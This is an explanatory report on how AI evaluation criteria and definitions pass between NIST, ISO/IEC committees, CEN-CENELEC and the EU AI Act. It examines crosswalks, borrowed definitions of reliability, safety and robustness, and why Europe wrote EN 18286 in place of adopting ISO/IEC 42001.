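# How AI evaluation criteria move between standards bodies, and what is lost on the way

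## Who writes AI evaluation criteria, and how one body takes them from another

An AI evaluation criterion is a stated property used to judge an AI system or the company behind it, together with any measure and threshold attached to that property. "The system shall be robust" and "the filter must catch at least 95% of harmful requests" are both criteria. To find out whether a system meets a criterion, an evaluator needs a test method, which is a procedure that produces the evidence.

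Standards committees, government agencies, lawmakers and AI companies all write criteria for AI, and they take many of them from one another. A company that sells in thirty countries would rather meet one criterion than thirty, and a committee that starts from a finished text has much less to draft. But whoever first set a criterion did so for a purpose, on some evidence, and for use in a particular setting. Together these justify the criterion, and the text that the next body copies often omits them.

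### The five kinds of body

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the US Department of Commerce, publishes voluntary guidance on AI. Its main text is the *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0*, published in January 2023, which divides trustworthy AI into named characteristics. Such guidance can still reach binding rules indirectly. Gornet and Maxwell (2024), in *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards*, point out that documents like NIST's may influence European standards by establishing themselves on the market. NIST also answers to the White House, which told it in the AI Action Plan of July 2025 to delete references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. The online edition of the framework now carries a notice that a revision is under way. A body that borrowed from the 2023 text may soon be using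 wording that NIST has dropped.

International standards come from committees in which countries vote. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), both private associations of national standards bodies, run a joint committee on AI called ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (SC 42). ISO says the committee was created in 2017 and has the American National Standards Institute as its secretariat. By July 2026 it had published 44 standards and had 48 more in development, according to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards body. Under ISO's voting rules, a new project needs the approval of a simple majority of the committee's participating members, and at least five of them must nominate experts. The experts draft the text as individuals, not as representatives of their countries. The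 draft passes if two-thirds of the participating members vote for it and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against it. A working group may run experiments while developing a standard, but none of the six stages in ISO's outline requires them.

The European counterpart is JTC 21, a committee that CEN and CENELEC, two of the EU's three recognised standards organisations, set up in June 2021. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence* page, its role is to adopt suitable international standards, including those of SC 42, and to write European ones that support EU law. The relevant law is the AI Act of 2024, whose heaviest duties fall on "high-risk" systems, such as software for hiring, law enforcement or critical infrastructure. The European Commission asked for standards in ten areas, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity. The work ran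 late, and in October 2025 the organisations' technical boards called for a small drafting group to finish six of the most delayed drafts, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gave the delay as one reason compliance had become a heavier burden than expected, and it postponed the high-risk duties, as Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) summarises. The same month, CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the first of the requested standards, EN 18286 on quality management.

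Experts from companies, research institutes and public bodies can join the international and European committees through their national standards body, and their employers pay the membership fees. Gornet and Maxwell note that industry is the largest group of participants at ISO. This brings in people who know how products work, but also gives companies a chance to steer a text towards what they already do.

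AI safety institutes are government bodies that test advanced AI models and develop methods for testing them. The British one opened in 2023 and later became the AI Security Institute. The American one is part of NIST and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025. Both began without any power to stop a release, and they tested models that companies agreed to give them access to. Their influence comes from the test methods they build. Governments decide what the tests are for. For example, the tasks in NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026) include evaluations related to national security and studies of how far Chinese models repeat the Chinese Communist Party's talking points.

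AI companies also write criteria for themselves. A safety framework is a company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. Anthropic published one in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within a year. These policies mainly rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that trigger stronger safeguards when a model reaches them. The company sets the thresholds, and it usually also runs the tests and decides whether its model has passed. It can revise the policy at any time unless a law or contract prevents it.

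### The routes of transfer

A transfer occurs when one body takes all or part of a criterion or test method from another. The smallest transfer is a quoted definition. The AI Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, which is nearly identical to the definition in ISO/IEC Guide 51, a guide that ISO and IEC wrote for people who write product safety standards. In the guide, harm means injury, or damage to health, property or the environment. The AI Act also covers harm to fundamental rights such as privacy and non-discrimination, so the definition now has to work for harms it was not written for. An engineer can estimate how badly a machine might injure someone, but for violations of rights, *AI and Product Safety Standards Under the EU AI Act* (Pouget and Zuhdi, 2024) finds that the existing risk management standards require companies to decide what is acceptable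 and give them no meaningful guidance on how.

A body can also adopt another's whole text, which is routine between the international and European organisations. The Vienna Agreement of 1991 lets ISO and CEN plan projects jointly. According to CEN-CENELEC's *ISO and IEC* page, CEN gives priority to work with ISO provided the international standard meets European legal and market requirements and large players outside Europe also use it. IEC and CENELEC made a similar arrangement in 1991, renewed it in Dresden in 1996, and renewed it again on 17 October 2016 as the Frankfurt Agreement. They vote on a draft at the same time, and if it passes, CENELEC ratifies the European standard while IEC publishes the international one. If IEC turns a project down, CENELEC writes the standard itself and keeps IEC informed, according to *Vienna and Frankfurt Agreements* by SESEC, a European standards office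 in China.

These agreements account for a large part of Europe's standards. CEN-CENELEC's *Enormous potential for the future* (2021) reports that about one in three European standards was identical to an ISO standard in 2021. The share is much higher for electrical standards. Gornet and Maxwell put it at 73%, and CEN-CENELEC puts it at 80%, including standards that are only based on IEC's.

The clearest case of adoption in AI is SC 42's vocabulary of terms and concepts. The endorsement notice in ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2022) records that CEN-CENELEC approved the text "without any modification". Under CEN-CENELEC's rules, standards bodies in 34 countries must then implement it. Portail Qualité's *Trustworthy AI* (2024) lists other adoptions by April 2024, including SC 42's guidance on risk management and its reports on bias and on the robustness of neural networks. But in 2024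 JTC 21 declined to develop two key standards jointly with ISO/IEC, on risk management and on trustworthiness, because of what ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024) called the specificities of the European context.

A crosswalk is a table that pairs the clauses of one framework with those of another, without copying text between them. NIST has published several for its own framework. The compilers assert that two clauses correspond, and a company that has met one may conclude that it has largely met the other. Whether the company is right depends on how closely the clauses match in substance, which a table of clause numbers cannot show. European standards for the AI Act include a stricter version of the crosswalk, an annex that pairs each clause with the legal requirement it supports. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) describes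 how consultants appointed by the Commission check that pairing.

Lawmakers can adopt criteria that another body wrote and decide how binding to make them. In 2019 an expert group convened by the European Commission published ethics guidelines with seven requirements for trustworthy AI, including transparency and non-discrimination. The Commission said these guidelines inspired the duties in its draft AI Act. Gornet and Maxwell report that the European Parliament then proposed listing general principles for all AI systems, taken directly from the seven requirements, but that the final Act, five years after the guidelines, recalls them only in a recital. A recital is a part of the preamble that explains a law and creates no duties of its own. The Act's articles impose related duties for high-risk systems.

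Software and people also carry criteria from one body to another. In 2024 the British institute released Inspect, a program anyone can use to run tests on AI models. Users who run a ready-made test in such a program also adopt the test's prompts, settings and scoring rules, perhaps without reading them. People similarly carry habits and vocabulary between bodies. SC 42 appointed a representative to JTC 21 in October 2021 and later formed a group to consider JTC 21 projects for joint development, according to the meeting notes of ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024). The overlap is closer at national level. Luxembourg's AI commission has 28 delegates, who can follow and contribute to both committees, according to Portail Qualité.

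### What a harmonised standard adds

Most standards are advice, but a harmonised standard, which is a European standard written at the European Commission's request, gains legal force when it is cited in the EU's Official Journal. Under the AI Act, anyone who follows it has a presumption of conformity, which means the law assumes that their product meets the requirements the standard covers. According to the Commission's *Standardisation request AI Act*, these are the requirements in Articles 9 to 15, which run from risk management to accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

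To give a standard this status, the Commission first sends a request that lists the legal requirements to cover. JTC 21 drafts a text, and the national standards bodies vote on it. The Commission then compares the result with the law and decides whether to cite it. EN 18286 completed this process on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. An international standard can follow the same process if the Commission finds that it fits the law. The Commission considers the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001, the international management standard for AI, out of line with what the Act requires.

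A company must normally show by its own means that it complies with the law, but if it follows a harmonised standard, the burden shifts to the authorities to show that it does not. Providers of certain high-risk systems can also skip an outside assessment if they apply harmonised standards. Following the standards is voluntary in theory, but Gornet and Maxwell conclude that companies have little practical alternative. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2016, in a case about Irish building material, that harmonised standards form part of EU law. A definition that SC 42 wrote as voluntary guidance can therefore gain legal force with no change in wording and end up determining whether a regulator has a case.

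Gornet and Maxwell think the method does not extend to fundamental rights. Whether someone has suffered discrimination depends on circumstances that a court has to weigh, and in their view no technical standard can certify the answer in advance. Bisconti and Galisai are more hopeful about standards and argue that without them, every provider would invent its own proof and every assessor would have to judge it from scratch. The two positions are closer than they look, since Gornet and Maxwell accept standards as a way to spread good practice, and Bisconti and Galisai accept that a general AI standard cannot set the tolerable level of error for every field.

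### The five parts of a criterion

A criterion can be divided into a name, a definition, a measure, a threshold and a justification. For a filter that raises an alarm when someone sends a chatbot a harmful request, the name might be "reliable detection". The definition would state what counts as a harmful request and what counts as detecting it. The measure would be the share of correct decisions on a set of test requests, and the threshold would be 95%. The justification would explain why 95% on those requests is good enough for the people who will rely on the alarms.

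Any of the five parts can move without the others. A committee can keep the name and write a new definition, or keep the definition and let each company choose a measure. European rules for medical tests have a nearly complete set. Pouget and Zuhdi report that for diagnostic tests for HIV or the virus that causes COVID-19, the EU prescribes the number of experiments, whether laypeople or experts administer the test, the metrics to record and the thresholds to pass. AI standards are much less detailed. When the Commission's research centre assessed eight promising ones, it rated all of them middling or poor for maturity and detail. A transparency standard from the engineering association IEEE defines five measurable tiers of transparency, which is more than most offer, but it does not connect them to levels of risk, so a company cannot tell from it which tier its product needs.

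Standards bodies sometimes leave out part of a criterion on purpose. Bisconti and Galisai argue that a general AI standard should prescribe methods and leave thresholds to sector standards, since a rate of missed cases that is acceptable in content moderation would be unacceptable in medical diagnosis. That is a sound reason to omit a threshold, but the omission leaves a gap until someone writes the sector standard. It is unclear who will set thresholds for fundamental rights. According to Pouget and Zuhdi, standard setters at CEN and CENELEC feel that they have neither the expertise nor the authority to do so.

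### A number that keeps its value and changes its meaning

Construct validity is the degree to which a measurement captures the property it is said to measure. Social scientists developed the idea for things that nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence, and Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach applied it to computer systems in *Measurement and Fairness* (2021). Robustness, fairness and safety can't be observed directly either, so an evaluator has to pick a proxy, something easy to measure that stands in for them, and every proxy relies on assumptions. Jacobs and Wallach discuss an American health-care algorithm that used the cost of a patient's care as a proxy for the patient's need. The health system had spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so the algorithm underrated how much help Black patients needed, even if its cost figures were accurate.

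In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (2019), Andrew Selbst and colleagues described the "portability trap", the failure to see that a technical solution designed for one social setting can mislead or do harm in another. They were writing about algorithms and programmers' habit of prizing code that works anywhere. Standards committees prize general texts for much the same reason, and the argument applies fairly readily to evaluation criteria, since a proxy that works in one setting may fail in another.

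Suppose the chatbot filter has a sensitivity of 95%, meaning it flags 95 of every 100 harmful requests, and a specificity of 95%, meaning it lets through 95 of every 100 harmless ones. Its developers test it on 10,000 requests, half of them harmful. A second company then copies the criterion for a service where 1% of requests are harmful.

| | Test set, half harmful | New service, 1% harmful |
|---|---|---|
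| Harmful requests | 5,000 | 100 |
| Correct alarms | 4,750 | 95 |
| Harmless requests | 5,000 | 9,900 |
| False alarms | 250 | 495 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 95% | 16% |
| Share of all decisions that are correct | 95% | 95% |

The filter flags 95% of harmful requests and 5% of harmless ones, so a harmful request is 19 times as likely to set it off. On the test set, the odds that a request is harmful start at 1 to 1, and an alarm raises them to 19 to 1, or 95%. On the new service, they start at 1 to 99, and an alarm raises them only to 19 to 99, or about 16%. For 95% of alarms to be correct there at the same sensitivity, the second company would need a filter that wrongly flags about one harmless request in 2,000 instead of one in 20.

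The second company copied the number correctly, and its filter still meets the criterion. But where 95 alarms in 100 were right before, about five in six would now be false. The true figure could be worse, because this one assumes that the filter performs as well on the new requests as on the old, and Bisconti and Galisai warn that small changes in the data can cause large drops in performance. For a clinical standard, they suggest stating the minimum sensitivity and specificity together with the range of prevalence (the share of true cases) for which they hold. The same remedy would work here, so that anyone who copies the threshold also copies part of its justification.

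Four questions help show what changes when one body takes a criterion from another: what the criterion was for, what the borrower copied, what was lost, and whether anyone tested the criterion again in its new setting. Comparing the two published texts usually shows what the borrower copied. The original purpose and any later tests are harder to establish, because committees do much of their reasoning out of public view. ISO requires a user account for SC 42's working documents, and the European Ombudsman has questioned the Commission about how transparent and inclusive AI standard-setting is. An outsider who finds no published retest therefore cannot tell whether one took place, and the next borrower has no published results to check.

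## Trustworthiness: definitions from systems engineering in NIST's framework

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework divides trustworthy AI into seven characteristics, such as safety and fairness. NIST wrote some of the definitions itself and took others, including those of "reliable", "safe" and "robust", from ISO and IEC. The borrowed definitions come from a general vocabulary for information technology, and engineers working on machinery and conventional software wrote some of their wording even earlier.

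### Seven characteristics and their sources

The table follows the source notes in NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), the chapter of the framework that sets out the characteristics.

| Characteristic | Source that NIST gives |
|---|---|
| Valid and reliable | ISO 9000:2015 for validation; ISO/IEC TS 5723:2022 for reliability, accuracy and robustness |
| Safe | ISO/IEC TS 5723:2022 |
| Secure and resilient | ISO/IEC TS 5723:2022, adapted, for resilience; none for security |
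| Accountable and transparent | None |
| Explainable and interpretable | None for the definitions; two reports as further reading |
| Privacy-enhanced | NIST's own Privacy Framework |
| Fair, with harmful bias managed | None for fairness; an earlier NIST report for three categories of bias |

NIST calls the first characteristic, "valid and reliable", a necessary condition of trustworthiness, and its diagram shows it as the base for the others. This characteristic also has the most borrowed wording.

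ISO 9000 is the vocabulary of quality management, the discipline of making products that consistently meet their requirements. It defines validation as confirming, with objective evidence, that something meets the requirements for a specific intended use. TS 5723, ISO/IEC's *Trustworthiness* (2022), is a technical specification that defines trustworthiness and related terms for "systems and their associated services". Its introduction mentions AI only as one example of growing complexity, next to big data and the Internet of Things. The draft came from a working group directly under the joint committee JTC 1, not from SC 42, the subcommittee on AI.

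That group took its definitions of the characteristics from ISO's and IEC's terminology databases. When it found several definitions of one term, it generally kept those that best fitted trustworthiness. For example, it defines accuracy as the closeness of a result to the true or accepted value, a definition from ISO 17572-1, which is a standard on how digital maps for vehicles refer to locations. The definition suits maps because a surveyor can check the coordinates of a road junction. TS 5723 names fifteen characteristics, including usability and authenticity but not fairness or explainability, so NIST had to look elsewhere for those two. NIST also wrote its own text on accountability and transparency, although TS 5723 defines both.

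### Tracing "reliable", "safe" and "robust"

NIST quotes TS 5723, which defines reliability as the "ability of an item to perform as required, without failure", over a stated period and in stated conditions. The IEC's electrotechnical vocabulary uses almost the same wording in its part on dependability, the branch of engineering concerned with how long equipment keeps working. An engineer who tests a pump knows from its specification how much water it must move, at what temperature and for how many hours. If the pump stops or falls below the required flow, it has failed, and anyone can confirm this with a flow meter. The definition works because the specification settles the function, conditions, period and meaning of failure before the test begins.

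ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 chose a different definition of reliability. Its *Trustworthiness characteristics matrix*, a working group's comparison of definitions in AI standards, lists reliability as the "property of consistent intended behaviour and results". The wording comes from ISO/IEC 27000, a vocabulary for information security. It also appears in ISO/IEC TR 24028, the committee's 2020 overview of trustworthiness in AI, and in ISO/IEC 22989, the vocabulary that CEN-CENELEC adopted unchanged. A tester who uses this definition need not state a time period or any conditions. The American framework and the European standard therefore define reliability differently, and a company could meet one definition but not the other.

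NIST's definition of "safe" can be traced to software engineering. An ISO/IEC report on testing AI systems attributes nearly the same wording to ISO/IEC/IEEE 12207, a standard on the software life cycle. That standard defines safety as the expectation that a system will not, "under defined conditions", endanger life, health, property or the environment. NIST keeps the conditions and the list of harms, but changes the expectation to a statement of what AI systems "should" do. SC 42's overview instead takes its definition from Guide 51, the guide for product safety standards, which defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable. The AI Act nearly repeats that guide's definition of risk.

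Under the first definition of safety, an analyst lists the conditions of use and looks for dangerous states the system could reach. Under the second, someone must also decide how much risk people should accept. NIST's framework uses both. Its chapter on the characteristics quotes the first, but Measure 2.6, one of its recommended outcomes, also requires any remaining risk to stay within the organisation's risk tolerance.

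The definition of "robust" has the shortest traceable history. NIST quotes TS 5723 on a system's ability to maintain its performance "under a variety of circumstances". SC 42's vocabulary says "under any circumstances", and the earliest version in the committee's matrix is from its 2021 report on neural networks, with no older source. No system can meet SC 42's wording, because none performs equally well in all circumstances. The wording NIST quotes is too easy to meet, because a company can choose circumstances that its system handles well. NIST adds that robustness includes suitable behaviour in uses nobody anticipated at first, which a tester cannot sample in advance.

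### Sources that go missing

Inconsistent source credits make these definitions hard to trace. Just after quoting ISO 9000 on validation, NIST writes that the definition of reliability is "in the same standard", but its source note for reliability cites TS 5723. A reader who trusts the sentence would look for reliability in the vocabulary of quality management and could take it for a quality term. NIST credits the definition of validation to ISO 9000, while three SC 42 documents credit the same words to three other standards, on investigating computer incidents, on very small software firms and on software quality. All four credits may be correct, since standards copy definitions from one another, but a reader can't learn from them where the wording began or what it was for.

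The definition of trustworthiness has lost some of its context in later papers. TS 5723 defines it as the ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way. *Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) quotes this as the ISO definition of "AI trustworthiness" and adds "of an AI system" in square brackets. The addition is reasonable, since an AI system is a system and SC 42 had used the same definition in its own AI overview two years before TS 5723 came out. But a reader may now think the fifteen characteristics in TS 5723 were chosen with AI in mind.

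SC 42 defined controllability as a property of an AI system that lets a person or another outside agent intervene in how the system works. ISO/IEC took this definition into TS 5723, changed "an AI system" to "a system" and recorded the change in a source note. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (Raza, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) applies the general version to AI again. Little was lost in these moves, and readers can check this in the source note. NIST's chapter has shorter notes and does not record, for instance, that its quotation on accuracy leaves out the opening words "measure of".

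Researchers have also begun to use TS 5723 as a benchmark. Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding AI Trustworthiness*, reviewed 43 papers from two AI ethics conferences and linked the themes they found to its terms. They chose it because it is internationally recognised as a benchmark for technical systems, but a standard can be widely used without covering what matters about AI. They concluded that the field stresses technical precision and neglects social questions. That may well be right, but TS 5723 is an odd choice for reaching that conclusion because its vocabulary leaves out fairness.

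### The old definitions and a general-purpose model

A chatbot built on a general-purpose language model may have to summarise a lease, repair a program and suggest a name for a boat. Nobody has specified the required result for each of these tasks, and the conditions of use are whatever people type. Failure can also be hard to recognise, because a wrong summary may read as smoothly as a right one. According to the executive summary of NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), complexity often makes it difficult to detect and respond to failures in AI systems.

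The choice of what to count as a failure can greatly change the result. Suppose two reviewers read the same 1,000 answers. The first counts only factual errors and finds 20 failures. The second also counts missing warnings and needless refusals, and finds 70. The share of answers without failure is 98% by the first count and 93% by the second. If failures are independent, the chance that a user gets ten answers in a row without one is about 82% (0.98^10) by the first count and about 48% (0.93^10) by the second. Both reviewers have applied the ISO definition correctly, because it uses the phrase "as required" without specifying the requirements.

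The definition's phrase "for a given time interval" relies on the item staying the same, but a provider may update a language model several times a year. Ferrario and Hatherley call it update opacity when the same input gives a new output after an update and even expert users cannot tell why. Past test results may then describe a system that no longer exists. They propose that, before release, a provider should fix a profile of properties for each intended use, with a way to measure each property, and that it should tell users about changes that matter. Their example system has a single property, accuracy, and three levels of trustworthiness with boundaries at 0.68 and 0.9. They add that no general method can supply the right thresholds and that providers must justify them case by case.

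Accuracy can only be measured against a correct answer, so Raza and colleagues tie each accuracy score to something definite, such as a reference answer, a program that checks results or the final state of a simulated environment. A model's score on a multiple-choice test can still depend on whether the tester compares the probabilities the model assigns to the options or grades an answer it writes. Written answers also vary with settings such as the amount of randomness, so the framework requires testers to record the method and the settings. For a question with no accepted answer, such as whether an essay is good, it allows another model to act as judge, and accuracy then means agreement with that judge.

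The definition of safety depends on "defined conditions", which are harder to enforce for a chatbot than for a machine. An engineer can fence off a machine and define who may approach it. A chatbot company can write conditions of use, but people who want harmful instructions will ignore them, and some will try to get around the safeguards. A developer who tested only the permitted uses could call the system safe under the definition without having tested the misuse that worries people most.

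These problems shrink when the use is narrow. If an insurer uses the same model only to sort letters into six categories, it can define a correct result, collect typical letters, count the mistakes and repeat the count after each update. The old definitions then work about as well as they do for a pump. NIST defends its framework in a similar way. It writes that choosing metrics and thresholds requires human judgment, that the characteristics must be balanced in the context of use and that they rarely all apply in one setting. It also wants accuracy tests to use realistic data representative of the expected use.

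The defence is sound for the insurer, since a fixed threshold from NIST would have been wrong for most readers. It helps the model's developer much less, because a developer who releases a model for almost any purpose has no single context in which to balance the characteristics. The framework's definition does not settle what "as required" should mean for such a model. The insurer cannot fully make up for this, because it may not know how the model was trained or when the developer will change it.

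### What a crosswalk pairs

Most companies are more likely to open a crosswalk than to trace definitions through ISO's databases. NIST lists more than a dozen crosswalks, most of them supplied by outside organisations. Microsoft supplied the one for ISO/IEC 42001, the international management standard for AI, and INCITS, the American standards body for information technology, supplied several others. The left-hand column usually lists the framework's recommended outcomes, which NIST numbers under the four functions Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. The rows below are from the ISO/IEC 42001 crosswalk that NIST hosts.

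| Outcome in NIST's framework | Headings from ISO/IEC 42001 in the same row |
|---|---|
| Govern 1.6: the organisation can inventory its AI systems | Resource documentation; data, tooling, computing and human resources |
| Measure 2.1: test sets, metrics and testing tools are on record | Communication of incidents; verification and validation; technical documentation; resource documentation |
| Measure 2.5: the system has proved valid and reliable | Verification and validation; deployment; technical documentation; information for users |
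| Measure 2.11: the organisation has evaluated fairness and bias | Impact on individuals and groups; societal impacts |

An inventory in Govern 1.6 is a list of all the AI systems an organisation has. The headings on the right concern what a system uses, such as data, tools, computers and staff. A bank could document all of these for its credit model without knowing that its marketing department runs a chatbot, which would then be missing from both the inventory and the resource records. The pairing shows that whoever compiled the table saw a connection, and good resource records would help someone build an inventory. But it doesn't show that a company that meets one side has met the other, or that the same evidence would satisfy both.

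The row for Measure 2.5 has a deeper mismatch, because NIST asks for a system that has proved valid and reliable, while ISO/IEC 42001, a management system standard, covers how an organisation runs its processes. The headings on the right name activities such as testing and documentation, and an organisation can carry these out properly and still find that its system is unreliable. In the row for Measure 2.1, a heading on communicating incidents is matched to an outcome about recording test sets, without explanation.

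The table also has errors. Clause B.2.2 is labeled "AI policy" in some rows and "Customers" in another, and B.3.2 is labeled both "AI roles and responsibilities" and "Management review inputs". Govern 5.2 appears twice, first with five clauses and then with a single different one. To find out which label is right, a reader would need the standard, which ISO sells. Yet the listing rules in NIST's *Crosswalk Documents* call for a resource that is free to use online. The rules also require a crosswalk to reflect NIST's framework accurately, but they don't require the same for the other document.

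Several crosswalks pair the framework with a draft. Microsoft's uses the final draft of ISO/IEC 42001, which matters little because ISO normally allows only editorial changes after that stage. The crosswalk to ISO/IEC 42005, on assessing the impact of AI systems, uses a draft from an earlier stage, when national bodies could still change the substance. NIST posted it in August 2025, although ISO had published the final standard in May. An older table links the seven characteristics to the proposed version of the EU's AI Act. NIST does replace some crosswalks. In January 2023 it posted one to the final draft of ISO/IEC 23894, on risk management, and two and a half years later it posted a revised version based on the published standard and marked the old one as superseded (NIST, 2025).

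The blank cells in a crosswalk can be more useful than the full ones because they show where two documents do not overlap. NIST's *Crosswalk ISO/IEC 42005 Information technology* lists no counterpart for 8 of the framework's 19 categories, including the choice of metrics and everything under Manage, so a company can see at once that an impact assessment does not cover them. The crosswalk to ISO/IEC 5339, a guide to AI applications, has gaps in both directions. "Safe" and "privacy-enhanced" have no match in the guide's discussion of trustworthiness, while controllability, predictability and dependability have none in the framework. NIST notes that the two lists do not align exactly and explains that ISO/IEC 5339 drew mostly on SC 42's own documents.

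### Singapore and Japan

AI Verify is a testing framework and toolkit from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority. Its first crosswalk with the American framework (NIST, 2023) gives only clause numbers under broad headings. It pairs Measure 2, the category for evaluating a system's trustworthiness, with 11 of AI Verify's 12 headings, from transparency to societal well-being. A company can learn hardly anything from such a broad match about which test to run. The second crosswalk (NIST, 2025) covers generative AI and describes different aims for the two documents. NIST's document is meant to help organisations manage risks, while Singapore's is meant to help companies be transparent and build trust through standardised tests.

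NIST's *Crosswalk 2* compares the ideas in its framework with those in Japan's AI Guidelines for Business. It covers 39 topics and records "No differences noted" for 33 of them, including safety, fairness, and validity and reliability. A footnote explains that this means there are no major conceptual differences, not that there are none at all. The other six entries describe differences. On retiring an AI system, for example, the American text emphasizes safe procedures, while the Japanese text emphasizes what a company must tell the people affected. Because all the topics come from the playbook that accompanies NIST's framework, any concern found only in the Japanese guidelines would have no row of its own.

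NIST states that listing these tables does not imply endorsement or mean that either document in a table fully covers the other, and NIST (2023) describes the framework as something to use alongside other guidance. Others have claimed more for the Singapore crosswalk. Future of Privacy Forum's *Explaining the Crosswalk Between Singapore's AI Verify Testing Framework* describes it as a guide to how adopting one framework can help meet the criteria of the other. ZDNET's *Singapore and US sync up on AI governance* describes the aim as harmonising frameworks and lowering the cost of meeting several sets of requirements. A company does save money if it uses the table to find evidence it can reuse and then checks that evidence against the second text. Skipping the check saves more, but the company is then assuming the full coverage that NIST disclaims. A column stating whether one clause covers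 the other or only overlaps with it would make the check much quicker.

### When the source changes

These crosswalks all pair other documents with the framework of January 2023, except the second Singapore table, which uses NIST's 2024 supplement on generative AI. NIST is now revising the framework. The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) called for deleting material on misinformation, diversity and climate change, and in March 2026 NIST (2026) still listed those deletions among its tasks. By early December, more than sixteen months after the plan, NIST had not published a revised framework. It did release a concept note in April for a version aimed at operators of critical infrastructure, which will build on the framework while its text is still changing. In July it released a draft guide to documenting AI models and datasets, according to MLex's *NIST seeks input on draft version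 of US AI documentation standards* (2026).

The deletions could go well beyond single words and include Govern 3, one of the 19 categories, which covers workforce diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility. If NIST removes it, one row of the Singapore crosswalk will match eight headings to a category that no longer exists, and any renumbering would misalign the rows that follow. It is less clear whether the seventh characteristic will change. The plan does not mention fairness or bias, but NIST introduces fairness as a matter of "equality and equity", and an editor will have to decide whether that counts as a reference to diversity policy. The definitions from TS 5723 are safer because they concern none of the three subjects and the White House cannot change ISO's text.

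How a revision by NIST affects a borrowed definition depends on how the definition was borrowed. A document that cites the 2023 edition by date keeps that edition's meaning, including parts that NIST may since have withdrawn. If a document cites the framework without a date, its meaning changes when NIST publishes a new version, even if no one at the borrowing body has read it. Text pasted into a body's own rules stays the same until that body edits it. Each method has a drawback, but only with a dated citation can a later reader tell which text the borrower meant.

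In a second order, on 29 September 2026, President Trump told federal agencies to write "superintelligence" and "SI" in place of "artificial intelligence" and "AI", though existing legal definitions stay the same for now (Dickey, *AI by any other name*). The next day NIST updated its topic page on AI, now titled *Super intelligence* (2017), which still links to the "AI Risk Management Framework". In November NIST (2026) issued a draft vocabulary of attacks on machine learning that refers to "SI systems" throughout and is meant to inform other standards. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that other agencies have applied the order unevenly.

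NIST's framework adapted its description of an AI system from ISO/IEC 22989 and an OECD text, both of which still refer to AI. In the November draft, an "SI system" can be an ordinary chatbot, although AI developers typically use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical intellect beyond human ability. A foreign committee that borrows from the draft will have to work out that the term covers ordinary systems.

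## Quality and risk: why Europe did not adopt the ISO management standard

Article 17 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to run a quality management system. A provider is a company or public body that develops a system, or has one developed, and supplies it under its own name. ISO and IEC had published ISO/IEC 42001, their management system standard for AI, in December 2023, eight months before the Act entered into force. CEN and CENELEC could have adopted it under their usual agreements. Instead, their AI committee, JTC 21, wrote a new standard, EN 18286, and the Commission gave it legal force in October 2026.

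CEN and CENELEC did adopt the ISO text in 2026, as a voluntary standard. According to *BS EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026* (2026), a page from the British standards body BSI, the requirements and guidance are the same as in the 2023 original. The same working group of JTC 21 handled both this adoption and EN 18286. DIN, Germany's standards body, lists the group for the adoption of ISO/IEC 42001, and Naderi, Shahzad and Tirelli (2026) list it for EN 18286 in *EN 18286 Your Guide to the Next Major AI Quality Standard*, slides for a BSI webinar.

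ISO/IEC 42001 and EN 18286 differ in legal status. The catalogue of Estonia's standards body, EVS (2026), lists the related EU law for ISO/IEC 42001 as "None", while the catalogue of iTeh, a standards seller, lists the AI Act for EN 18286. A company can follow the ISO standard anywhere in Europe, but doing so gives it no presumption of conformity.

### Risk to an organisation's objectives

Under ISO/IEC 42001, managers must set an AI policy, assign responsibilities, plan for risks, provide resources, check the results and improve the management system over time. A certification body can audit this work and issue a certificate. According to DIN, the standard is meant to help an organisation use AI responsibly "in pursuing its objectives" while meeting its obligations to others. An annex lists controls, such as documenting where data came from. The organisation compares this list with its own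 risks, selects the controls it needs and records why it left out the rest.

This approach takes its idea of risk from ISO 31000, a risk management standard for any organisation. It defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", and the effect can be good or bad. ISO/IEC 23894 applies ISO 31000 to AI, largely by adding guidance to its existing clauses. Under both standards, the organisation sets its own objectives and decides how much risk to accept in pursuing them.

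That arrangement is sensible for many decisions. A retailer automating its stock orders can weigh the expected savings against the chance of empty shelves, and no outsider is better placed to do so. An organisation can also make protecting other people one of its objectives, and ISO/IEC 42001 requires it to assess how its systems affect individuals and society. But the organisation decides how much weight to give those effects against its other aims.

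### The Joint Research Centre's objections

In *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 brief, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) found that international AI standards tend to protect the objectives of the organisations using AI. Standards for the Act must address risks to the health, safety and fundamental rights of individuals, which the JRC considered a fundamentally different task. It saw little to build on in the ISO/IEC work on risk management and pointed to European product safety standards as a better reference, although these would need new material on software and on rights.

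It also wanted standards to cover products as well as organisations. It expected them to apply to each product from the first idea, when a developer can already identify some risks, to monitoring and updates after sale.

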